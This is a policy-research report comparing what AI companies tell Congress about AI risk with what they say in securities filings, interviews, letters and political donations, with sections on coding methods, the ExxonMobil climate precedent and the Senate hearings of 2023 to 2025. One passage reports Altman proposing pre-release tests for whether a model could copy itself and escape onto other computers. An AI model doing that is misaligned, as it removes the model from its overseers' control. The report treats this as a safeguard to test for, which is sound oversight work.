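# How consistent AI companies' risk claims are across testimony and other venues

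## What is being compared and where companies speak

AI companies describe the technology's dangers to many audiences. Their executives testify to legislatures and give interviews, their policy staff answer government consultations and write to lawmakers about bills, and companies that sell shares to the public must disclose risks to investors. These statements have grown into a large public record since 2023, when the US Congress began a run of hearings on how to regulate AI, and much of that record covers the same few questions. This report examines whether what a company tells a legislature about AI risk matches what it says elsewhere and what it says later. Legislators can seldom test a company's claims themselves, so comparing them with the company's other statements is one of the few checks they have.

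Six developers account for most of the statements:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and has filed in confidence to list its shares, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains as a duty to balance shareholders' interests against humanity's long-term benefit.
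- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models.
- Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and has released many of its models for anyone to download.
- Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and also builds models of its own.
- xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the Grok chatbot and merged into Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.

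### Three kinds of claim

Larkfield is a company used in all the made-up examples here. Its chief executive says there is a one-in-ten chance that advanced AI kills millions of people. This is a claim about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, vast damage or loss of human control. Larkfield also says its tests would catch, before release, a model able to help build a biological weapon. This is a claim of safety readiness, meaning that the company can detect, prevent or contain dangerous behaviour or misuse of its models. Finally, Larkfield says nobody should release the most powerful models without a government licence. This is a claim about regulation.

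A company's views on the size of a risk, on regulation and on its own precautions are worth separating because they can change independently. Larkfield could hold the same view of catastrophic risk for three years and still change its mind about licensing, perhaps because it now prefers outside audits. It could also think that the danger is grave and that its own precautions are good. Two statements can contradict each other only if they address the same question, so the basic unit of comparison is the statement pair, meaning two dated statements on one question, compared to see whether both can be held at once.

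Many apparent contradictions disappear once it is clear what each statement is about. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May 2023 that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had deployed so far "vastly outweigh the risks", and in the same opening remarks called government intervention critical for "increasingly powerful models". Both statements appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). A person can consistently believe both, because the first is about existing products and the second is about future ones.

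### The venues

A venue is a place where a company makes claims to a particular audience under particular rules. The rules differ a lot, as the table shows for the United States.

| Venue | Who speaks, who drafts | Who asks questions | Oath, and the price of a false statement | When the text appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Chief executive or senior officer; staff and lawyers draft the prepared statement | Legislators, aloud and then in writing | Sometimes an oath; perjury if sworn, and other crimes can apply if not | Video usually the same day, transcript often weeks later, printed volume later still |
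| Closed forum with published statements | Executives or technical leaders; the company drafts | Legislators, in private | Usually no oath; mainly reputation | Statements soon after; the discussion usually stays private |
| Consultation response | The company as a body; policy and legal staff draft | Usually nobody | Usually no oath; false-statement law can apply | When the agency or the company posts it |
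| Letter on a bill | A policy chief or chief executive signs; policy staff draft | Nobody formally | No oath; mainly reputation and lawmakers' goodwill | At once, later, or only through a leak |
| Policy paper or essay | The company or a named leader; staff often help | Nobody | No oath; mainly reputation | On a day the company picks |
| Interview | An executive, briefed but unscripted | A journalist or podcast host | No oath; reputation, and possible investor lawsuits | Within hours or weeks |
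| Securities filing | The company and the officers who sign; outside lawyers draft | The regulator's staff | Usually no oath; investor lawsuits and regulatory penalties | Often months after a first confidential draft |

Testimony includes prepared statements, oral answers and written answers, which witnesses and companies produce under different conditions. In the Senate, a witness usually files the prepared statement 24 to 72 hours ahead and then gives a shortened version aloud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Senators ask questions, which their staff often draft. Afterwards they can send questions for the record, which the company answers in writing, with time to consult its lawyers. Prepared statements and written answers are therefore good evidence of what the company wanted to say. An oral answer is weaker evidence of settled policy,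 though it may be better evidence of what the witness thinks.

According to the Congressional Research Service, most Senate committees rarely require an oath at hearings on legislation, but sworn testimony is more common at investigative and confirmation hearings. The Judiciary subcommittee that heard Altman swore in its witnesses, as was the committee's custom. An unsworn witness still faces some legal risk. A U.S. Senate compilation of committee authorities lists false statement and obstruction of congressional proceedings as crimes, along with perjury.

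Senate rules require a committee to post a transcript or recording of an open hearing within 21 business days. The printed volume can take far longer, and the one for the May 2023 hearing is dated 2024. Besides the spoken testimony, it contains Altman's written answers to four senators and letters from parties who did not testify, including the AI company Stability AI, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union.

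In the same transcript, senators also compare statements across venues. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read Altman an old line of his about superhuman machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence. Richard Durbin cited a podcast on which Altman had discussed whether AI companies should have the same legal immunity as online platforms. Blumenthal also said he had talked with Altman privately. Such conversations leave no text, so the public record is only a sample, and probably not a random one, of what companies tell legislators.

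Closed forums fall between private meetings and hearings. In late 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, hosted a series of them, including one on AI's risks. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from his Senate office, lists fifteen guests. Two came from the six companies above, and both had technical jobs: Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness. Readers can compare their written statements with what their chief executives said elsewhere, but can't see what the senators asked or how the guests replied.

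A company can propose something bold in a policy paper with little chance of having to live with it. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* says that companies can float sweeping ideas they know will go nowhere and still claim to have warned Washington. A letter supporting strict rules in a pending bill is better evidence of a company's position than an essay praising strict rules in general, because the bill might pass and the company would then have to comply with it.

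Securities filings, by contrast, give companies a reason to disclose every risk. A company must include risk factors, which are warnings to investors about what could hurt the business, and it risks lawsuits if it leaves out an important one. Lawyers write with that in mind. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) names Wilson Sonsini as the law firm for Anthropic's share offering, and Cooley and Wachtell as the firms for OpenAI's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts about 69,800 words in the risk-factor section of Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the section warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning may show what the company's leaders believe, or only what its lawyers thought prudent to include.

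Filings also make it harder to date a pair of statements. Anthropic submitted its draft confidentially on June 1, 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced at the time, and the press was reporting on the public version in late October. For almost five months, outsiders could not compare the text with what the company was telling lawmakers. Securities law also limits what a company may say in public while it prepares to sell shares, so an executive's silence in a summer interview could be only legal caution. SpaceX went public in June and Anthropic in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, so their shareholders can now take an interest in what the companies say in every venue on the list.

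### Four patterns of inconsistency

A reversal is a statement that contradicts an earlier one by the same speaker or company. For example, in 2023 Larkfield's chief executive tells a committee that the government should license powerful models, and in 2025 the same person tells another committee that it should not.

With cross-venue divergence the audience changes and the date hardly does. In a single month Larkfield assures a regulator that its controls on dangerous behaviour are reliable and warns investors that it may be unable to control its models. Here it's much harder to plead that circumstances changed. (It is still possible to plead that the two texts answer different questions, "do the controls work now?" and "might they fail some day?", and sometimes that plea is right.)

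Omission occurs when a speaker makes a relevant claim in one venue but leaves it out in another. Larkfield's chief executive puts the odds of catastrophe at ten percent on a podcast. Two weeks later, before a committee that has asked about the gravest dangers of AI, the executive talks only about deepfakes and jobs. All of that testimony may be true. Omission is the hardest pattern to establish because witnesses have only a few minutes, answer the questions they are asked, and can't repeat everything. At a hearing on copyright, there would be no reason to expect the executive to mention the ten percent figure. The case is stronger when the question plainly called for the missing claim, or when the speaker repeatedly leaves it out before one kind of audience.

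The last pattern is a gap between what a company says and what it does. Larkfield's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In it, Larkfield promises to complete tests before every release, but it then releases a model in March and finishes the tests in May. Evidence of what a company did has to come from release dates, incident reports, spending records or people inside the company, and the company will often dispute the account.

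### When a change of position is reasonable

None of these patterns proves bad faith, least of all a reversal. AI models and the evidence about them change quickly, and a statement about the safety of a 2023 system is not a promise about a 2026 one. Governments change too, and a company might want a licensing agency under one administration but not trust the next one to run it. A company that repeated its 2023 testimony word for word in 2026 would be consistent, but it might have failed to account for these changes.

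Anthropic's statements on transparency are a fairly clear example of a changed position. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, and spoke of "demanding real transparency" from developers. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to verify safety claims and ultimately block dangerous models. The company cited the speed at which models were improving and pointed to its own Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. The later position doesn't strictly contradict the earlier one, since transparency can be necessary without being sufficient.

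In 2026, OpenAI first backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability, then dropped it and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an article on the AI-policy news site Transformer, reports that the switch came within weeks of employees voicing disappointment. The technology probably changed little in that time, so internal pressure or a new reading of the politics seems the likelier cause. Switching for those reasons need not be discreditable, since employees can be right. A change counts against a company when the company conceals it or explains it with a reason that was just as good before the change.

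### Who speaks for a company

The comparison assumes that each statement can be attributed to the company, which is often disputed. Testimony that a chief executive gives under that title counts as the company's statement, as does any document the company signs. So do statements by policy chiefs such as Chris Lehane at OpenAI and Sarah Heck at Anthropic, who explain their companies' proposals to the press. But even with a chief executive, it matters when they made a statement and in what role. The Altman line that Blumenthal read out came from a personal blog post in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, so it is evidence of what Altman believed then, not of OpenAI's position.

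It is harder to tell when a researcher speaks for a company. Madry spoke at the Senate forum as OpenAI's head of preparedness, so his statement counts as the company's. A researcher who posts a personal estimate of the odds of disaster speaks for one person, although someone close to the work may know things that the company's official text leaves out. Trade associations write for many members at once, and a company can let its association fight a bill while it says something milder under its own name. An association's letter therefore can't be used as one of the two statements in a pair for any member that hasn't endorsed it.

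The sharpest disputes are over political money. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, have given it $25 million. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI describes this as personal activity, says the company has given nothing to any super PAC, and states that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It asks the public to judge the company by what it says and does publicly.

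Transformer disputed how distant OpenAI was from the network. Nathan Leamer, who runs a nonprofit affiliated with the network, told the site by text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding the project, and later that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that it and its affiliates had never received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that Lehane was consulted when the network was starting up and has no current involvement. Leamer's messages give one insider's view of the arrangement and do not establish that there was a corporate donation.

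*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to counter the Brockman-backed network. If personal donations counted as company speech, OpenAI would be contradicting itself, because its president and some of its employees have funded opposing sides.

Anthropic itself gave a total of $40 million to Public First Action, on the condition that none of it be used to influence elections. Many observers assumed the first gift would pay for campaign advertising before that condition became widely known, Transformer reported in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The group has ties to three super PACs (Axios, 2026), and a restricted gift can still free other money for campaigns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately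 gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Industry-wide totals hide these distinctions. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) combines money from companies, executives and investors into a total of more than $180 million. That total is reasonable for measuring influence but not much use for deciding whose position the money reflects. For that purpose, it is best to treat a donation as the conduct of whoever made it. A company's donation can be compared with its own statements, while an executive's personal donation shows what that executive wants and bears on the company only to the extent that other evidence connects the two.

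## How statements are coded, and what systematic studies have found

Anyone who reads enough transcripts will find examples of all four patterns. It is much harder to tell how common they are, or whether one company is more consistent than another, because a reader looking for contradictions tends to forget the many statements that agree. Social scientists usually address this problem with content analysis, in which they sort texts into categories using written rules that other people can apply and check.

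### From documents to statement pairs

Researchers should choose documents by a rule set before they read them. The rule might cover everything the six companies told Congress from 2023 to 2026, every response they sent to a federal consultation, and every essay their chief executives signed. Researchers who choose after reading will tend to keep documents with good quotations and leave out dull ones, so the contradiction rate they report will depend mostly on their taste.

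Researchers then extract each claim and record its speaker, date, venue, scope (what it covers, such as current products or future models) and conditions (what must be true for it to apply). Suppose Larkfield's chief executive tells a committee in 2023 that the company would support licences for the most powerful models if the law left small developers alone. In 2025, Larkfield opposes a bill that would license every developer. A researcher who recorded only "supports licensing" and "opposes licensing" would conclude that the company had reversed its position. Recording the scope and condition shows that the two statements are compatible.

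Researchers next pair claims on the same question, and the pairing rule can change the result considerably. Suppose Larkfield changes its mind once about licensing, making five statements in favour and then five against. If the researchers compare every statement with every other, 25 of the 45 pairs conflict, or 56%. If they compare each statement only with the one before it, one of the nine pairs conflicts, or 11%. Comparing consecutive statements is better for counting reversals. For measuring divergence across venues, it makes more sense to pair statements made in different venues within, say, three months of each other.

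This scheme compares pairs of statements, so it doesn't fit omissions, where one of the two is missing. Researchers can instead list the occasions when a question plainly called for the claim and count how often the speaker made it.

Someone then removes the names of companies, people and products from each pair, and two other people code it separately. A coder who already distrusts OpenAI will probably read an ambiguous pair harshly if the name is visible. Blinding is imperfect, because anyone who follows AI will recognise Altman's best-known lines without his name. People from outside the field may therefore make better coders, though they will need more help with the technical terms. The coders decide only whether one person could hold both statements at once. Whether the company had a good reason to change its position should be judged separately and later, with the names and dates restored.

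### How far two coders agree

The researchers also have to report how often the coders agreed. A bare percentage flatters them, because two people who marked pairs at random would still agree fairly often, especially if most pairs fall into one category. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on every pair and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

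Take an invented set of 100 statement pairs:

| | Second coder: conflicting | Second coder: compatible |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: conflicting | 20 | 10 |
| First coder: compatible | 10 | 60 |

The coders agree on 80 pairs, so p_o is 0.80. Each marks 30 pairs as conflicting and 70 as compatible. By chance they would both choose "conflicting" 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the time and both choose "compatible" 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 of the time, so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is therefore 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means the coders achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. By a common rule of thumb, that is moderate agreement.

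If the first coder published her 30 conflicting pairs as a list of contradictions, the second coder would remove ten and add ten others. The rate of contradiction could therefore be anywhere from 20%, counting only the 20 pairs both coders marked, to 40%, counting all 40 that either marked. Readers who saw only the published list couldn't tell which ten of its pairs the second coder disputed.

The problem gets worse when contradictions are rare, as they probably are, since companies repeat much of what they say about AI. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, both coders mark two as conflicting and 88 as compatible, and each coder marks five more as conflicting that the other marks as compatible. Raw agreement rises to 90%, but kappa falls to about 0.23. Each coder would list seven conflicts, and the other would agree with only two of them.

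### A list of contradictions

*Artificial Guarantees* is a list compiled by ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The group describes it as a collection of inconsistent statements, "shifting baseline tactics" and broken promises by the major AI companies. In September 2025 the list had nine entries, four about Amodei and Anthropic and five about Altman and OpenAI. Two of the nine were identical. Each entry has a "What They Say" line and a "What They Do" line.

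ControlAI gives no rule for choosing entries, no count of the statements it looked at and no coding procedure. It presumably collected the pairs that looked most damning, which is normal for a campaign. But a blind coder would find several of the pairs hard to classify.

One entry contrasts the view that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority with lobbying for a system in which companies pay fines only after a catastrophe. These positions don't contradict each other, because the view is about the size of a risk and the lobbying is about regulation. But a person who thinks the danger is extreme might be expected to want earlier enforcement, so it is fair to ask Amodei about this. In another entry, Amodei wants governments to create testing and auditing regimes, while Anthropic lobbies against the testing and auditing in a California proposal. Whether these positions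 conflict depends on what Anthropic objected to in the proposal.

Altman's entries show that conditional statements are hard to code. ControlAI pairs his warning that AI going badly would mean "lights out for all of us" with a later prediction that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work) will "change the world much less than we think". Someone could believe both, because the warning describes what would happen if things went wrong, while the prediction describes what he expects to happen. But the change of emphasis is large, and two careful coders might well disagree about whether the statements are inconsistent.

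The strongest entry is about conduct. Under "What They Say", ControlAI lists a promise by Anthropic not to advance the state of the art in AI capabilities. Under "What They Do", it lists the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic advertised as a model that "raises the industry bar for intelligence". If Anthropic made that promise without conditions, the release broke it. Judging that requires the promise's exact words, but ControlAI paraphrases the promise and quotes only the advertisement.

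Even if every entry were a real contradiction, the list could not show how often companies contradict themselves, because it doesn't give the total number of statement pairs. Eight distinct conflicts among 40 pairs would be a rate of 20%, and eight among 4,000 would be 0.2%. The list also can't be used to rank companies. That version had no entries on Meta, Microsoft, Google or xAI, which could mean that they were more consistent, that they said less about catastrophic risk and so gave critics less to compare, or that ControlAI spent less time on them.

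A single sound entry in a list can still prove that a particular contradiction happened. Researchers could also use ControlAI's list in a proper study, by mixing its pairs with pairs drawn at random from the same speakers and testing whether blind coders picked out ControlAI's.

### The ExxonMobil precedent

The closest precedent for a systematic comparison across venues is *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017), which examined whether the oil company had told the public something different from what its own scientists and managers were writing. Supran and Oreskes collected 187 documents, including the papers ExxonMobil had put forward in its defence. For the company's public statements, they used advertorials from *The New York Times*, which are paid advertisements in the style of opinion columns.

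They marked the passages in each document that accepted or doubted that global warming is real and human-caused, and then assigned the document an overall position. One author coded all the documents. To check the coding, both authors independently coded 36 randomly chosen documents and agreed on the overall position in 89% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.85.

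Climate science advanced during the decades Supran and Oreskes covered, so doubt that was sensible in 1980 might have been misleading in 2000. They therefore set cut-off dates. They counted doubt about whether the planet was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt about the human cause as reasonable up to 1995, because that was when the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, first reached each conclusion.

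| Type of document | Number | Taking a position | Accept human-caused warming | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% | 11% mixed, 4% reasonable doubt, 2% doubt |
| Other publications, such as speeches and conference papers | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% mixed, 17% doubt |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% | mostly reasonable doubt |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% doubt, 7.5% mixed |

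The percentages cover only the documents that took a position, so the 81% for advertorials means 21 out of 26. The result for internal documents also depends heavily on the cut-off dates, because nearly all of those documents predate the 1990 IPCC report. Without the allowance for reasonable doubt, 11 of 18 internal documents are coded as mixed, and only three plainly accept human-caused warming. The allowance seems right, but the finding that 80% of internal documents accepted human-caused warming is weaker than it sounds.

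Timing also complicates the comparison. Most of the internal documents come from before 1990 and the advertorials run from 1989 to 2004, so the differences between them could reflect a change in the company's view, although that change would have been odd when the evidence for warming was getting stronger. The peer-reviewed papers are better evidence that the company's claims differed by venue, because in the late 1990s and early 2000s ExxonMobil's scientists were publishing papers that contradicted its advertorials from the same years.

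Supran and Oreskes also measured omission by looking for any mention of stranded assets, meaning reserves of oil, gas and coal that a company could not burn or sell if governments limited emissions. They found the idea in 24 documents, seven of them internal, and in no advertorials. There is less reason to discuss the value of reserves in an advertisement than in a planning memo, so the absence from advertorials suggests selective omission but does not prove it.

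ExxonMobil objected to the study, and an AI company could raise every one of its objections. Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development, published a comment in the same journal in 2020. According to InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020), Swarup complained that the study covered a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, which the environmental group Greenpeace had "cherry-picked". Oreskes and Supran had already answered a similar charge in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017), where they replied that the company was itself relying on a handful of sentences from two advertorials, both of which were already in the study.

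Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, later searched the newspaper's archive for more documents and worked through 1,448 advertisements, most of them about other topics. Adding the new material lowered the share of advertorials expressing doubt between 1989 and 2004 from 81% to 72% (28 of 39). Across all years, the share was 51% (31 of 61). Doubt was still the most common position, so the conclusion held, but the headline figure varied by 30 points depending on which documents were counted, which is a good reason to fix the set in advance.

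Swarup also objected that the study used Mobil's advertisements to show inconsistency with Exxon's research, although the two companies were separate until 1999. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, replied that their citations named the company behind each advertorial. They argued that Mobil knew the science too, citing a 1983 Mobil report that discussed the possibility of serious warming, and that the merged company had inherited responsibility for both. Anyone coding xAI's statements faces a similar question now that xAI is part of SpaceX, and the answer should go into the coding rules before coding starts.

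The most important methodological objection came from Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor whom ExxonMobil paid to review the study. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* quotes her complaint that the coders were "as non-blind as could be imagined". The investigators did the coding themselves, and Oreskes had already written on Twitter in 2015 that of course Exxon had misled the public. Supran and Oreskes noted in their reply that Swarup had cited the review without disclosing the payment, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it.

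Those are good reasons to read Neuendorf's review sceptically, but they don't answer her point about blinding. Two coders who expect the same result can agree 89% of the time and both be biased in the same direction. A moderate bias could hardly have produced a gap as wide as the one between 83% and 12%. A study of AI companies is unlikely to find a gap that wide, so it would need blind coders more.

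Supran and Oreskes later used a method that relies less on judging each document. In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), they ran a topic model, which is software that groups words that tend to occur together, on 180 of the company's texts. They found that ExxonMobil had overemphasised some terms and topics in public and avoided others. This method can detect emphasis and omission, but it can't show whether two particular statements conflict.

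The ExxonMobil study depended on decades of internal documents that journalists had obtained, and on dates from the IPCC after which doubt was no longer reasonable. Both are mostly missing for AI. No equivalent body has settled how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a coder can check an AI company's statements against each other but has no agreed standard for judging whether a reassuring statement was misleading when the company made it.

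### AI risk in annual reports

Annual reports suit content analysis because companies file them every year, in a fixed format and under legal duties. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. For 2024, about a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but did not mention it in the description of their business.

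To see what the companies were worried about, two of the authors independently labelled 444 sentences from 50 companies. Their agreement figures show why kappa is worth reporting:

| Type of risk | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 90% | 0.80 |
| Competitive | 82% | 0.60 |
| Reputational | 95.5% | 0.75 |
| Societal | 93% | 0.82 |

The two coders agreed most often about reputational risk, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for it than for legal risk. Few sentences mentioned reputation, so the coders could agree often just by leaving the label off.

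Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the 50 filings dealt mostly with legal and competitive concerns. Among the risks to society, companies most often mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and breaches of privacy. The researchers found no disclosures about dangerous AI capabilities or about AI putting people out of work. The sample included Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which had no public shareholders then and filed no such reports. The large technology companies also tended to blame others for societal risks, such as customers who misuse a model, and rarely acknowledged their own part in building it.

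The study alone can't establish that the absence of dangerous capabilities from these filings is an omission. Companies have to disclose risks that matter to the business and its investors, which leaves out many harms to everyone else. To call the absence an omission, one would also need to show that the same company was describing these capabilities as a risk in another venue at about the same time. The filings cover 2024, well before Anthropic's prospectus listed human extinction among its risk factors.

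Jaworski and Sutton (2026) have since done the same kind of study on UK companies in *The AI Risk Observatory*, using a language model for most of the coding. They gathered 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 publicly listed companies. Software picked out 24,189 passages with AI-related terms, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash model then sorted them into categories such as uses of AI and risks from it. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The 2025 share is close to the American figure for about the same period, since most reports published in 2025 cover the previous financial year.

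They also graded how informative each passage was. A sentence warning that AI is evolving fast and may affect the business counted as boilerplate. To count as substantive, a passage had to describe a specific mechanism and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets, such as a budget and a deadline for making particular systems comply with the EU's AI Act. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports met that standard on AI risk. Most of the reports that mentioned AI as a risk only named an area of risk.

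So a count of mentions is a poor guide to what companies disclose. A company could mention AI risk in every filing and every hearing, and look consistent across both venues, while giving details in only one venue.

Jaworski and Sutton checked the model's coding against 474 passages that one person had labelled. The model caught 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risk were labelled correctly. It did much worse at sorting risks into ten types, where its labels overlapped with the person's by only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also flagged 40 passages as describing harm that AI had already caused, and all 40 were wrong. These figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the annotator went back over every disagreement with the model and chose the label that seemed right, but nobody reviewed the passages where the two had agreed. There was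 also no second annotator, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed.

On this evidence, language models are useful for finding claims but less reliable at making fine distinctions between them. Deciding whether two statements conflict requires such a distinction, because the answer often depends on a single condition. Newer models would probably do better than Gemini 3 Flash, but researchers would have to test that on pairs of statements. For now, it would be sensible to have a model extract claims from a large body of consultation responses and have people judge whether pairs of claims conflict.

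Using language models to code statements also raises two problems. Removing the speaker's name from a famous quotation may not blind the model, because its training data may have included both the quotation and the name. The model's developer may also be one of the companies under study, as Google would be if researchers used Gemini to code Google's statements. Researchers could reduce this second problem by using models from several developers and checking each against human coders.

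### A study of six Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) applied content analysis to testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. She used thematic analysis, in which a researcher marks passages, looks for recurring ideas and groups them. Her passages were mostly about three lines long.

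Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values, so heavy regulation would be somehow foreign. She argues that together these ideas pushed current harms, and the option of slowing development, out of the discussion.

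She observes that Altman told the senators OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with problems such as climate change and cancer, but said that current systems could not yet do so. At a later hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. A researcher who recorded claims from the senators' summaries would credit the industry with a stronger claim than Altman had made.

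Leach reports no second coder and no measure of agreement, and she illustrates her themes with examples instead of counting them. This is common in thematic analysis, but it makes some of her interpretations hard to check. For instance, she places Altman among those who treat AI as inevitable. She acknowledges that he never explicitly claimed this, but she finds the assumption throughout his testimony. A second coder might have agreed, or might have thought he was only talking about how to release a technology that already existed.

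The main limit of Leach's study for judging consistency, though, is its choice of material. Only three of the 21 witnesses spoke for one of the six companies: Altman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Brad Smith for Microsoft. Each appeared once, so the study includes no later testimony from the same company that could show a reversal. The hearings also covered different subjects, including journalism and election deepfakes, so a change in what witnesses talked about from one hearing to the next may only reflect a change in what the senators asked. Leach looked for what the participants had in common, and she treats the six hearings as a single body of talk. Her study is still useful evidence of what senators were hearing early on.

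## What company witnesses told Congress from 2023 to 2025

The last of the six hearings Leach studied was in 2024, but Altman and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified again in 2025, before a different Senate committee. Anthropic sent Amodei to the Senate in 2023 and its head of policy, Jack Clark, to a House committee in 2025. Earlier and later testimony can therefore be compared for three of the six companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no witness at any of the five hearings.

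| Date | Committee and majority | Title | Company witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, Democratic | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Altman |
| July 25, 2023 | Same | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | Amodei |
| September 12, 2023 | Same | Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | Smith |
| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee, Republican | Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation | Altman and Smith |
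| June 25, 2025 | House Select Committee on China, Republican | Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead | Clark |

### Altman's plan in May 2023

In his opening remarks, Altman said only that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements for models above some level of capability. He gave a firmer version to John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone. He then asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman named three:

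- A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
- A set of safety standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. His example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.
- Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

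When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, Altman said yes and added that OpenAI had "been calling for this". He also agreed that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by revoking its licence. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the licensing threshold should be. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power that goes into a model, but he would rather define the threshold by what the model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Under his proposal, small companies, open-source developers and independent researchers would face lighter rules.

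Altman told Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for "what these models are capable of today". He said reaching AGI might take a long time. He also thought the United States should lead in setting international standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, sat on the same panel and did not go as far. She argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. When Graham asked her whether there should be a new agency, she said "I don't think so". He told her he couldn't understand how she could say that, but she kept to her position.

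### Altman's answers in May 2025

*Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), the prepared statement for his second appearance, is mostly about economic benefits, data centres and the contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. In one short paragraph on safety, Altman wrote that AGI will not reach its potential unless it is safe, that its capabilities will "create new risk areas", and that OpenAI tests its models relentlessly and leads the industry in transparency. He did not ask for licensing, compulsory tests or audits in the statement.

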